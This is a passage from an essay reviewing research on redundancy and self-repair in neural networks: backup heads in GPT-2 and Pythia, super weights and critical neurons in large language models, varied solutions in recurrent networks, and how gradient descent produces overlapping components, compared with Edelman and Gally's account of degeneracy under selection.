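Choosing neurons by how much they changed can make ordinary variation look like repair. About 60% of the neurons in these layers hardly reacted, and the other 40% shifted slightly, some up and some down, with their changes largely cancelling out. With thousands of neurons shifting, some will have risen, so picking the largest rise afterwards will always turn up a "repairer". A neuron that starts with an unusually negative contribution is also more likely to rise than to fall. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the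 contributions of the top neurons can add up to more than the total repair.

Ahmad and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their units from the weights alone, before they disturbed anything. How strongly each later unit responded correlated with how closely its input weights aligned with the output of the disturbed neurons, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on the model. So the weights of the undamaged model roughly predicted which units would respond most. But the alignment predicted a unit's ordinary contribution about as well as its response, and it did not predict whether the unit would oppose or reinforce the signal.

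Patrawala and colleagues suggest that undamaged models erase some of what they write because layers add candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not suit the context. In Llama 3.1 8B, these corrections between neighbouring layers were most frequent on numbers, dates, punctuation and line breaks, whose meaning depends heavily on context. A line break had 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Corrections per token rose by about one for each additional thousand tokens of preceding text. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that erasure is useful in normal operation.

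Anti-erasure therefore requires training, since the correction between layers is absent early on, but it does not require past selection for repair. Gradient descent can shape the erasing neurons because they already act on text when nothing has been removed. The compensation appears when an experimenter removes what they oppose.

### Iterative inference

The iterative inference hypothesis explains why a later head would start doing an earlier head's job, while rescaling and anti-erasure do not. Under this hypothesis, a later head does whatever the earlier heads have left undone. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head that does a task probably also writes a signal that the task is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it.

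One experiment offered as evidence for this hypothesis added a head's own output to the input it reads. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, and the effect grew as the experiment added one, three and five times its output. This is expected if the output includes a signal that the task is done. But other heads contributed more, and some did a mixture of both. The hypothesis doesn't predict these increases, so the experiment supports it less than the GPT-2 medium example suggests.

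Rushing and Nanda also point out another difficulty for the hypothesis: some tasks depend on long chains of components, which a network can't easily repeat at every depth. The S-inhibition heads of the indirect-object circuit, for example, need the output of earlier heads and steer later ones. The hypothesis may hold only for tasks that a single head can do.

Like the other mechanisms, iterative inference can arise without selection for repair, because gradient descent can strengthen a later head whenever the earlier ones miss something in ordinary text. It is also the mechanism most likely to produce degenerate parts. The earlier and later heads are degenerate if they respond to somewhat different texts, since their functions then overlap on some texts and differ on others. They are closer to redundant if they differ only in the order in which they act.

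### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with size. They used the indirect-object task and six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. They ablated the heads that copy the correct name and divided the resulting repair into three parts:

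fall in margin = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct effect removed, R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of rescaling.

In a separate experiment on GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads triggered a repair of 0.97. Of this 0.97, reduced suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. With twenty or more heads removed, the other components supplied at least twice as much repair as reduced suppression.

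The ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the Pythia models at the same loss of direct effect, 0.5.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change in margin | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Share of the loss restored | about 110% | about 24% |
| Copy suppression in the intact model, as a share of the margin | about 25% | about 5% |

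The smallest model did slightly better with the heads damaged than intact, while the largest lost most of what the heads had supplied. This is partly because the large model suppresses the correct name less to begin with, so ablation releases less suppression. Other attention heads also replaced less of what was lost in the large model. In a second comparison, with a loss of about 0.8, the response of the other heads made up about 80% of the loss that remained after reduced suppression in the 410M model and about 9% in the 12B model.

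Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot. In the four smaller models, the preference for the correct name rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell, whereas in the two largest it peaked at the output. Suppression would then correct the overshoot, and repair would be a side effect. In saved versions of four models from different stages of training, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

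This finding fits poorly with one by-product explanation of spare parts, that networks have overlapping components simply because they have room for them. A 12-billion-weight model has far more room than a 410-million-weight one, yet it restored less. The trend also held in the OPT family of models, but only on the indirect-object task. The 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model compensated strongly on factual prompts, so large models do not lose the ability to compensate in general.

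Self-repair also occurs without drastic ablation. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54. People round weights to make models cheaper to run, so this kind of damage occurs in practice, although it comes after training and can't have shaped the repair.

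Ahmad and colleagues found what may be parallel pathways in newer models. In Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, two neurons together carried more than half of the verdict on whether a statement was true. Disturbing both neurons changed the later units more than disturbing either one. When the disturbance was small, the change was also larger than the two separate changes combined, whereas independent pathways would produce a change equal to their sum. As in the double-knockout test in yeast, the excess suggests that each neuron carried some of the signal when only the other was disturbed. The experiments covered a single task, so they don't show whether the two neurons differ on other tasks.

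### Components without backups

Rushing and Nanda report that models do not seem to repair the loss of previous-token heads, which copy information from the token just before, or of induction heads, which use such information to continue repeated sequences. The report is anecdotal, and they published no measurements for it. Their method would also miss much of what previous-token heads do, because these heads have little direct effect to repair and matter mainly through the later heads that read their output. Gong and colleagues ablated induction heads, but their results don't settle the question either, because they didn't separate backup heads from heads that matter even without the ablation.

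The evidence for single weights is much stronger. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in the third layer of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, which is close to guessing on most of them. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

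This "super weight" sits in a feed-forward layer, where it makes one number in the residual stream extremely large. That number persists through all later layers, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shifts the model's predictions towards common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the" at 9%. Restoring the large number without the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

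Later work mostly confirms the finding. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. They then zeroed the largest weights in five other models, most of them newer, and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the second test can't support that, because the original study had already shown that most large weights are dispensable. Super weights are the ones that cause a spike in activity, and the researchers did not look for spikes in the second group of models.

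Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found vulnerable points in two of the same families with a different search. They added noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons (single numbers in the output of a layer's components) by how much they reacted, and silenced them one by one until the model failed. Across 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, silencing as few as three neurons was sometimes enough, although one model took 28. In the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose base versions had survived the loss of their largest weights, silencing four neurons raised perplexity from under 20 to several hundred thousand or more.

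One 70-billion-weight model gave "Paris" as the capital of France a probability of 74% with one neuron silenced, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with three. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a joint effect of the three neurons. If so, it is a small case of overlap, since any one of them is enough to keep the model working. But the third neuron might also be critical on its own, and silencing it alone would distinguish between these explanations.

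Models that route each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks have a similar weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a very small group of experts that are crucial to such models.

Backups plausibly develop for functions that sometimes go unperformed on ordinary text, which would explain why some components have them and these do not. Name-copying heads sometimes miss names, so a later head that catches them is useful. The super weight produces its enormous activation on every text, so later layers never have to operate without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest a similar explanation for induction and previous-token heads, which the model may need on every prompt. Spare genes follow much the same rule in the model of Nowak and colleagues.

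Training experiments fit the idea that the rest of the network relies on super weights staying unchanged. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of a small model, OLMo-1B, its accuracy on a science test fell from 61% to 26%, which is about chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once.

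### Single points of failure and the claim of inevitability

Edelman and Gally claimed that selection inevitably produces degeneracy. A model that one missing weight can disable would be a counterexample only if training is selection, because their claim does not apply if training is instruction.

Even for someone who does believe it, the counterexample is weak. Edelman and Gally did not claim that every part has a substitute. About a fifth of yeast genes are essential, and yeast is certainly a product of selection. Llama-7B can lose 7,000 of its largest weights with little harm, so by a crude count of the parts it can spare, it is at least as tolerant as yeast, though a weight is a much smaller part than a gene. Edelman and Gally's claim would be doubtful if a system shaped by selection had no overlap anywhere, but these models have plenty of overlap.

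Super weights are a bigger problem for the natural dropout conjecture, which holds that networks develop backups because training occasionally breaks their components. If components often broke at random, losing a super weight would do the most damage, so backups for super weights should have been among the first to develop. Their absence means that either training rarely breaks this part of the network or breakages do little to produce backups. The conjecture could still hold if only the later heads and layers break often, but that pattern would need an explanation.

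## Different solutions in networks trained from different starting points

When researchers train several networks on the same task from different random weights, the networks often end up doing it in different ways. Researchers call this degeneracy too, and some of them cite Edelman and Gally when they do. The word now covers three properties, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others:

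- **Degeneracy** in the original sense is a relation between different parts of one system whose functions partly overlap.
- **Solution degeneracy** is the existence of many differently built networks that perform the same task. It belongs to a set of networks and not to any one of them.
- **Parameter degeneracy** is the existence of directions in which a network's weights can change without changing its behaviour.

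A network can have both solution degeneracy and parameter degeneracy even when neither of its weights can compensate for the loss of the other. Suppose a network with two weights computes y = a × b × x, and the task is to multiply the input by 6. The weights a = 2 and b = 3 solve the task, and so do a = 1 and b = 6, which is solution degeneracy. Doubling a and halving b in either solution leaves the output unchanged, which is parameter degeneracy. But if either weight is set to zero, the output is zero.

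A fully dormant backup head adds some parameter degeneracy, because its weights can change freely while the primary heads are present. But the same is true of a head that never affects the answer, so finding that weights can change freely doesn't show that a network has backups.

### Which of these the 2001 claim concerns

Edelman and Gally claim that selection produces degeneracy among overlapping systems inside one organism. Solution degeneracy matches their other claim, that selection needs a varied population to work on. Parameter degeneracy is most like a mutation with no effect, which neither claim covers.

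In Edelman's theory, each brain develops differently, so two people who recognise the same face presumably do it with somewhat different circuits. This is solution degeneracy across people, but selection in his theory takes place among neuronal groups within one brain. Networks trained from different random weights correspond to a group of people, not to the repertoire of neuronal groups in a single brain, so their different solutions can't show that learning within one network is selection.

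### Comparing 3,400 recurrent networks

Most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Neuroscientists use them as simple models of brain circuits. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained such networks with identical settings and got qualitatively different solutions, which they could sort into a handful of classes.

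Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how far such solutions differ and what changes the spread. They trained 3,400 networks, in groups of 50, on four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Training stopped soon after a network's error fell below a fixed threshold, so all the networks on a task did it about equally well. They then compared the networks at three levels:

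- **Behaviour:** They doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay, and measured how much the networks' errors varied.
- **Dynamics:** They fitted each network's activity with a linear rule that predicts the next step. The distance between two networks is the difference that remains after rotating one rule to match the other as closely as possible.
- **Weights:** They took the smallest distance between two networks' recurrent weights over all ways of renumbering the neurons, because renumbering doesn't change what a network does.

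The table shows how four factors changed the spread between networks.

| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal signals from the random ones it started with. Networks that learn few features stay close to their different starting points, so their dynamics differ. Networks that learn many features end up with similar dynamics, but their weights change more and end up further apart. Harder tasks force more feature learning, which partly explains why they also make networks' dynamics more similar and their weights more different.

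To test the effect of size, Huang and colleagues varied the width while holding feature learning constant, because wider networks normally learn fewer features, which can increase the spread. The smaller spread in weights may still be partly built into the measure, because they divided the distance by the number of weights, which grows with the square of the width. If the individual weights of two networks differ by the same typical amount at every size, the distance grows only in proportion to the width, so doubling the width would halve the measure. The smaller spread in dynamics and behaviour does not have this problem.

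These effects seem to come from constraints. Fewer dynamics can solve a harder task, and a penalty on complicated weights rules out some solutions. Gradient descent trained all the networks, and they did not compete with one another. In a plain summary under the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest using small networks or weak feature learning to imitate the variety found among animals. Experimenters can therefore adjust how much the solutions vary without any selection.

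### Two ways to switch rhythm

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks, each with 100 neurons, to switch between four rhythms: theta, alpha, beta and gamma, from slowest to fastest. A brief pulse selects the rhythm, and the network's output is the average activity of all its neurons. The training error depends only on how much of the output's power falls in the right frequency band, so it doesn't constrain how a network produces the rhythm.

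The networks switched from alpha to beta in two ways. In seven of them, the neurons mostly stopped oscillating at the alpha frequency. In the other 13, the neurons kept oscillating at alpha but fell out of phase with one another, so their alpha oscillations cancelled in the average. In one of these networks, the neurons' alpha oscillations were on average almost twice as strong after the switch as before, yet alpha had disappeared from the output.

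Yamaguti and Nakamura say that this resembles degeneracy in biological circuits, cite Edelman and Gally, and conclude that "the trained network exhibits degeneracy". But their evidence concerns the set of 20 networks. They classified each network as using one of the two methods, and did not show that any network could use the other if its own failed.

Their silencing experiments show that the networks tolerate some losses poorly. They held the ten fastest neurons in each network at their average activity, which stops the neurons from oscillating but keeps their steady contribution. In the typical network, beta and gamma power fell to essentially zero. Silencing the ten slowest neurons in the same way left 79% of beta power and 96% of gamma power. Nearly all the neurons help produce theta, and silencing any ten abolished or strongly suppressed it. Ten neurons out of 100 is a large loss, and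 the fast neurons may be needed only to start the rhythm, so the networks could still tolerate smaller losses. Even so, these networks have clear solution degeneracy and no visible substitute for their fast neurons.

Yamaguti and Nakamura attribute the method each network learned to its starting point. The networks probably also trained on different random sequences of rhythms, so the starting weights may not be the only cause. Either way, which of the two methods a network learned depended on chance, and the researchers kept all 20 networks.

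### Solutions that separate training runs miss

Training from many starting points finds only some of the solutions that exist. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from one trained network and moved through its parameter degeneracy in small steps:

1. Calculate the directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the output.
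2. Take a small step in these directions, either at random or towards greater internal difference from the original network.
3. Use a few steps of gradient descent to bring the output back to that of the original network.
4. Recalculate the directions whenever the output drifts too far, and continue.

They tried this on recurrent networks that store the last signal on each of three channels. Each signal has two possible values, so there are eight states to store. The original networks stored each state as a fixed point, a hidden state that stays put when no input arrives. After a random walk, the eight fixed points were gone. The hidden state now kept moving within one of eight regions, mostly in directions that don't affect the output, so the network still stored the signals.

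Random walks produced networks that differed from the original, by standard measures of internal difference, about as much as independently trained networks differ from one another. Walks steered towards difference produced networks that differed much more than that, even though their weights moved less. The comparison set of independently trained networks was small, but a second experiment gave a similar result. In an image classifier with 22 million weights, a steered walk changed the weights by 1.3%, and accuracy on a standard test fell by less than 1%. Yet the new network's internal signals were less similar to the original's than those of seven other trained models and an untrained one.

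*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports a similar result from a different method. The researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity predictable from that of earlier networks. The later networks kept information in patterns of activity that changed over time instead of relying on fixed points. Some did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions outside their training.

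Separate training runs sample only a narrow range of the possible solutions. Gradient descent seems to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range without comparing any variants. Counting the solutions found in training therefore doesn't show how many the task allows.

### What happens as parameters are added

In experiments by Huang, Singh and colleagues, larger networks reached more similar solutions. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues trained image classifiers of different widths and found that wider ones had more parameter degeneracy, meaning that a larger share of parameter directions had almost no effect on the output. That share shrank as the number of image classes rose. A larger network can therefore have more nearby parameter settings that give almost the same output, even though training leads to a narrower range of solutions.

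In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) propose the behavioural recovery rank, a measure of how many directions in weight space a trained network needs. They rank the directions by how strongly a small change in each affects the output. They then reset the weights to a reference point, either all zeros or their values before training, and restore the learned changes in the highest-ranked directions only. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest number of directions that recovers a chosen level of performance. If it is much smaller than the number of weights, the network has a lot of parameter degeneracy.

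In the main experiment, small "student" networks learned to imitate a "teacher" network with ten hidden neurons, so the difficulty of the task was known. Each extra neuron gave a student 21 more parameters. Up to ten neurons, each one raised the rank by about 10.8, or half the number of new parameters. Beyond ten, when the student could already do the task, each one raised the rank by only about 1.7, or 8%, so almost all the new parameters were redundant.

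This slack did not consist of spare weights or neurons. Matveev and colleagues removed individual weights or neurons from the same students and counted how many parameters had to stay. That number kept growing past ten neurons. Each of the ranked directions combines weights from all over the network, so a network can have many unneeded directions but few unneeded neurons. This counts against the idea that extra capacity automatically becomes backup components. The evidence is limited, though, because they did not retrain the networks after removing parts, and refitting only the output layer closed much of the gap.

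The pattern also did not hold on MNIST, a standard test with images of handwritten digits. In networks with 32 to 160 neurons per layer, the rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, although it remained a small fraction of that number and accuracy hardly changed. Matveev and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks had not yet saturated the task. The result is tentative because they trained only one network at each width.

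### When different solutions count as degenerate

Finding many different solutions in trained networks is not enough to establish degeneracy in the biological sense. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) makes this argument about the control of movement, where many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same motion. Counting the solutions does not show whether they are interchangeable. To find out, a researcher must identify several solutions with the same behaviour, describe how each works inside, and test them in conditions they were not selected for. The paper cites an experiment on two crab stomach circuits that behaved alike at first, diverged under one disturbance, and stayed alike under another.

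The studies of trained networks meet this requirement to different degrees. Huang, Singh and colleagues tested their networks on longer trials, where the errors differed. Two of the steered walks also ended at networks that behaved differently from the original in new conditions. One recovered less well from disturbances, and the other lost its memory over long delays. Yamaguti and Nakamura report no test of whether their two kinds of network respond differently to a new condition.

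Learning a new task can also expose differences between networks that behave identically. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied a simple kind of recurrent network whose behaviour depends on only four quantities calculated from its weights. Six other quantities affect how the network learns but not how it behaves. Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four quantities but different values of the other six. The networks had identical activity and outputs, even with noisy input. When both began to learn a new task, their outputs diverged, and only one of them stopped improving for a while before continuing.

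Networks that behave identically can learn at different speeds. In the two-weight network, for example, let p = a × b, and let g be the slope of the error with respect to p. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to −g × b and b in proportion to −g × a, so p changes in proportion to −g × (a² + b²). The sum of squares is 13 for a network with a = 2 and b = 3, and 37 for one with a = 1 and b = 6. Both have p = 6, but the second initially learns nearly three times as fast.

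These hidden quantities can also preserve traces of a network's training. Ger and Barak simulated nonlinear networks that each learned one of two tasks and then the same third task. A simple classifier could tell from the hidden quantities which task had come first. Once the researchers added a little noise, the quantities that determine behaviour no longer showed this. In this case, the trace shows what the network learned, not whether it learned by selection.

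Even networks that pass Paclet and Duprat's test are degenerate only as a set. If one of Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks loses its fast neurons, the other 19 can't compensate unless someone runs the networks side by side or they belong to a population in which the others survive.

### How the tolerated error changes the count

The number of solutions to a task depends on how much error is allowed. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of neurons that are enough to produce walking in a simulation built from a connectome, a map of the neurons and connections in a nervous system. An earlier study had reduced the circuit to 148 neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues found that this reduced circuit's walking score was on average only 0.017 lower than the full simulation's.

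With a permitted loss of 0.05, this was the only circuit of its size that they could certify. With a permitted loss of 0.10, they found other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons. One substitution appears to account for at least some of the difference. Removing one neuron from the circuit raises the loss to 0.912, but replacing it with a particular other neuron brings the loss down to 0.078, so the second neuron counts as a substitute at a permitted loss of 0.10 but not at 0.05.

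The count also depends on the task. For two tasks in the same simulation, the best circuits the search found had 155 and 149 neurons and shared only 3 of the 11 neurons that the search could choose. All these results depend on the simulator and on a search that may miss circuits.

The other studies' results also depend on the chosen tolerance. Huang, Singh and colleagues allowed errors between 0.001 and 0.05, depending on the task, and more networks would have counted as solutions under looser limits. In the teacher experiment of Matveev and colleagues, the recovery rank levelled off at moderate tolerances but not at tight ones. A figure for solution or parameter degeneracy therefore means little unless the tolerance is also reported.

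This makes comparison with evolution harder, because natural selection can act on differences too small to detect in a laboratory, such as the slower growth of some yeast mutants. Circuits that researchers count as equivalent may therefore differ in ways that affect selection.

### Whether random starts and a many-to-one task are enough

A many-to-one task is one that many different networks can do. Such a task and random starting weights are enough to explain why separately trained networks differ. Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks show this most clearly, because two methods appeared among the 20 even though no one discarded any. Which solutions appear also depends on the bias of gradient descent, since steered walks and penalties on similarity reach solutions that ordinary training misses. None of this requires selection. Solution degeneracy is therefore likely even without selection, so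 finding it hardly changes the odds that learning is selection.

The results do support the weaker point that random starts produce the varied population that Edelman and Gally said selection needs. Training 50 networks, testing them all on longer trials and keeping the best would be selection, but without that last step the training only produces variants.

Random starting points and a task with many solutions do not explain overlap within one network, because some of those solutions, such as the two-weight network, have no spare parts. GPT-2 small has both name-mover heads and backup heads. A different training run might have produced different heads, but that doesn't explain why this network has both kinds.

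## How spare components arise during gradient training

Edelman and Gally argued that overlap arises within a system because selection can't assign responsibility for a trait to particular genes. Gradient descent doesn't seem to have this limitation. Backpropagation, which calculates the gradient, works backwards from the error through every layer and produces a separate number for each weight. If spare parts exist because responsibility can't be assigned, networks trained this way should have few of them, yet they often have many.

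### What backpropagation assigns

This objection to the premise succeeds. One backpropagation pass through GPT-2 small computes a gradient value for each of its roughly 124 million weights, so the 2001 argument's claim about responsibility is false for gradient training.

A weight's gradient measures how the error would change if that weight moved slightly and all the others stayed fixed, not how much of a correct answer is due to that weight. Suppose two parts of a network each supply half of a correct answer, and the error is at its minimum of zero. The gradient for every weight in both parts is then zero, as it would be if one part supplied 95% of the answer and the other 5%. Backpropagation assigns responsibility for errors, so when there is no error it doesn't favor either split.

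Selection has the same gap, so gradient descent satisfies the weaker form of the 2001 premise, that nothing favours one of two equally good arrangements. The 2001 explanation of why overlap persists may therefore be roughly right, but it then applies to any process that meets this weaker premise, not only to selection.

Spare components persist once they form because gradient training does not tend to remove them. A very small network makes it easiest to see why they form.

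### A network with two paths

Suppose a network has two paths to its output, each with two weights, a and b, that multiply together:

y = c₁a₁b₁ + c₂a₂b₂.

The constants c₁ and c₂ are fixed and set how useful each path is. The target output is 1, and training reduces the error ½(1 − y)². Write r for 1 − y, the part of the target still missing. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights of each path at the rates

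da/dt = r × c × b and db/dt = r × c × a.

If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Let u = a × b be the strength of a path. By the product rule,

du/dt = r × c × (a² + b²) = 2 × c × r × u,

because a² and b² both equal u. The solution is

uᵢ(t) = uᵢ(0) × exp(2cᵢR),

where R is the sum of r over the training so far.

If both paths start at 0.01 and are equally useful (c = 1 for both), they grow at the same rate and stop when their sum reaches 1, so each supplies half the output. Either would have been enough alone, but each training step strengthened both because strengthening either one reduced the error.

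Now make the second path half as useful, with c₂ = 0.5. Writing E for exp(R), training stops when

0.01E² + 0.005E = 1,

which gives E ≈ 9.75. The first path contributes about 0.95 and the second about 0.05. The weaker path still grew almost tenfold, and it stopped only because the stronger path had removed the error. How much it ends up contributing depends on where the paths started. If both start at 0.1, it contributes 0.15, and if both start at 0.0001, it contributes 0.005.

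Weight decay, used in many training runs, shrinks all the weights a little at every step. This can also remove the weaker path, which eventually shrinks faster than it grows. Two equally useful paths shrink at the same rate, so both survive. The effect of redundant components also depends on the architecture. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a solvable model with a single attention layer, in which redundant heads add noise that persists unless the model's attention normalisation suppresses it. The paper contrasts this with another kind of task, where redundant components become harmless in the long run.

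### How far this resembles selection

Exponential growth, with a separate rate for each path, is also how competing strains of bacteria grow. Let p₁ be the first path's share of the total strength u₁ + u₂. Then

dp₁/dt = p₁ × 2r × (c₁ − c̄),

where c̄ is the average of c₁ and c₂ weighted by the two shares. Biologists use an equation of this form, the replicator equation, for the shares of competing types in a population. A path gains share if it is more useful than average. A path that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, just as selection can't favour a variant that doesn't exist.

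However, the resemblance comes from multiplying weights together, which gradient descent doesn't require. If each path had only one weight, w, that weight would grow at the rate r × c whatever its size, even from zero. With three weights in each path, a path's proportional growth rate would rise as the path got stronger. The table shows how two equally useful paths end up sharing the output when one starts at 0.02 and the other at 0.01.

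| Weights multiplied in each path | Contribution of the path that started at 0.02 | Contribution of the path that started at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The more the two paths compete like strains of bacteria, the more one takes over and the less capacity is left in the other. The version of the network that least resembles selection shares the work most evenly, so spare capacity in this network is a poor sign of a selection-like process.

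The two-path network does not show self-repair. If an experimenter removes one of its two equal paths, the output falls from 1 to 0.5. This drop equals the removed path's direct effect, so nothing has made up for the loss. Further training would soon double the remaining path's contribution, but self-repair requires a later component that responds to earlier ones, and this network has none. The network explains why a second name-copying head might form, but not why that head copies more when the first is missing.

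### Several induction heads in one small model

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how spare heads form in a small model with two layers of eight attention heads each, no feed-forward layers, and no dropout. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to look them up in the context, as an induction head does.

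For a while, the model guessed between the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%. By the end, all eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree, head 3 most strongly.

Ablating any one of these heads had almost no effect on accuracy, except that ablating head 3 lowered it by about one percentage point or slightly more. Singh and colleagues then kept one head at a time and ablated the other seven. Accuracy was 98% with only head 3 and 75% with only head 2. With all the heads except head 3, it was also about 98%. The heads' effects seemed to add up, as in the two-path network, except that here ablating any one head barely changes the final accuracy.

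They also trained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each of the eight heads learned the task on its own, though more slowly than the full model, so the extra heads sped up learning but were not necessary. Similarly, in the two-path network, two equal paths that start at 0.01 bring the output to 0.99 about 8% sooner than one path can, because each path has to grow less.

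Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the error. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, and in the full model it emerged first and was the strongest. But a simple race doesn't explain why Head 1 came second in the full model, when it was the third slowest on its own. Head 3 may have helped Head 1 learn.

They also tested whether later heads form to correct the errors of earlier ones, an idea close to the iterative inference hypothesis but applied to training. Head 3 on its own gave the wrong answer on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If the other heads had formed to correct these errors, they should do unusually well on those sequences. Most did worse on them than they did overall, probably because the sequences were hard for every head. One head's accuracy was 65% overall but 56% on these sequences.

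The results of the second test fit the idea better. Singh and colleagues gave each head perfect attention, so that only its ability to copy labels mattered. Head 3 made more mistakes on two of the five labels, where heads 1 and 5 made almost none. They also trained the model with head 3 and one other head at a time, and the order in which the other heads learned still didn't match the order in the full model. They conclude that the evidence is mixed.

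The differences in copying are a small sign of degeneracy, because heads that do the same task have different strengths, but a single artificial task can't show much more than that. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives a clearer example from a two-layer model trained on ordinary text. The method estimates how complex a component is on a chosen kind of text and tracks this estimate through training. The model had two induction heads that specialised in different data. On GitHub code, the complexity of one peaked several thousand steps later than that of the other. These heads overlap in function but differ in where they apply it, as degeneracy requires, although neither is a dormant backup.

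### Heads that change roles

A component can also take over a job long after the model has learned the task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. They identified the circuits for four tasks, including the indirect-object task.

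Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens but suddenly stopped being one after about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which continues sequences such as Monday, Tuesday. It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable through these changes.

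The models' method also stayed the same. For the indirect-object task, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step in the circuit came from the kinds of head they had identified at the end of training. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, where name-movers and copy-suppression heads act on the output. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. In these models, the copy-suppression heads help with the task by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the right name's score.

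Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that self-repair keeps performance stable through such changes, but they didn't test this. The natural dropout conjecture of McGrath and colleagues depends on events like the sudden loss of head 4.6, but that loss may not have been a breakage. In the two-path network, once the paths together supply the full output, the error stays at zero if one path grows while the other shrinks by the same amount. Random noise in training can shift the balance between the paths in this way, and shrinking the weights shifts it towards the more useful path. So one head may decline because another has become better at the same task. The saved versions of the model are too far apart in training to show which change came first.

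*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports the same kind of turnover for subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are". A few heads in the later layers contribute most of the effect, and one head often contributes more than half. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 dominated early in training, and head 13.7 later replaced them. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training (step 143,000). The leading heads often changed after the model's behaviour had settled.

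Schaub (2019) conjectured, in *What are Neural Networks made of?*, that useful features first arise by chance in several copies and that training later needs fewer of them. The evidence from language models doesn't show a general decline in copies. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models used larger circuits for the same tasks, with more heads in the same roles instead of more specialised ones. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which find relevant information far back in a text and copy it, in 45 saved versions of an OLMo-2 model. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. These results come from a single training run, and the abrupt rise may depend on its settings, according to the paper.

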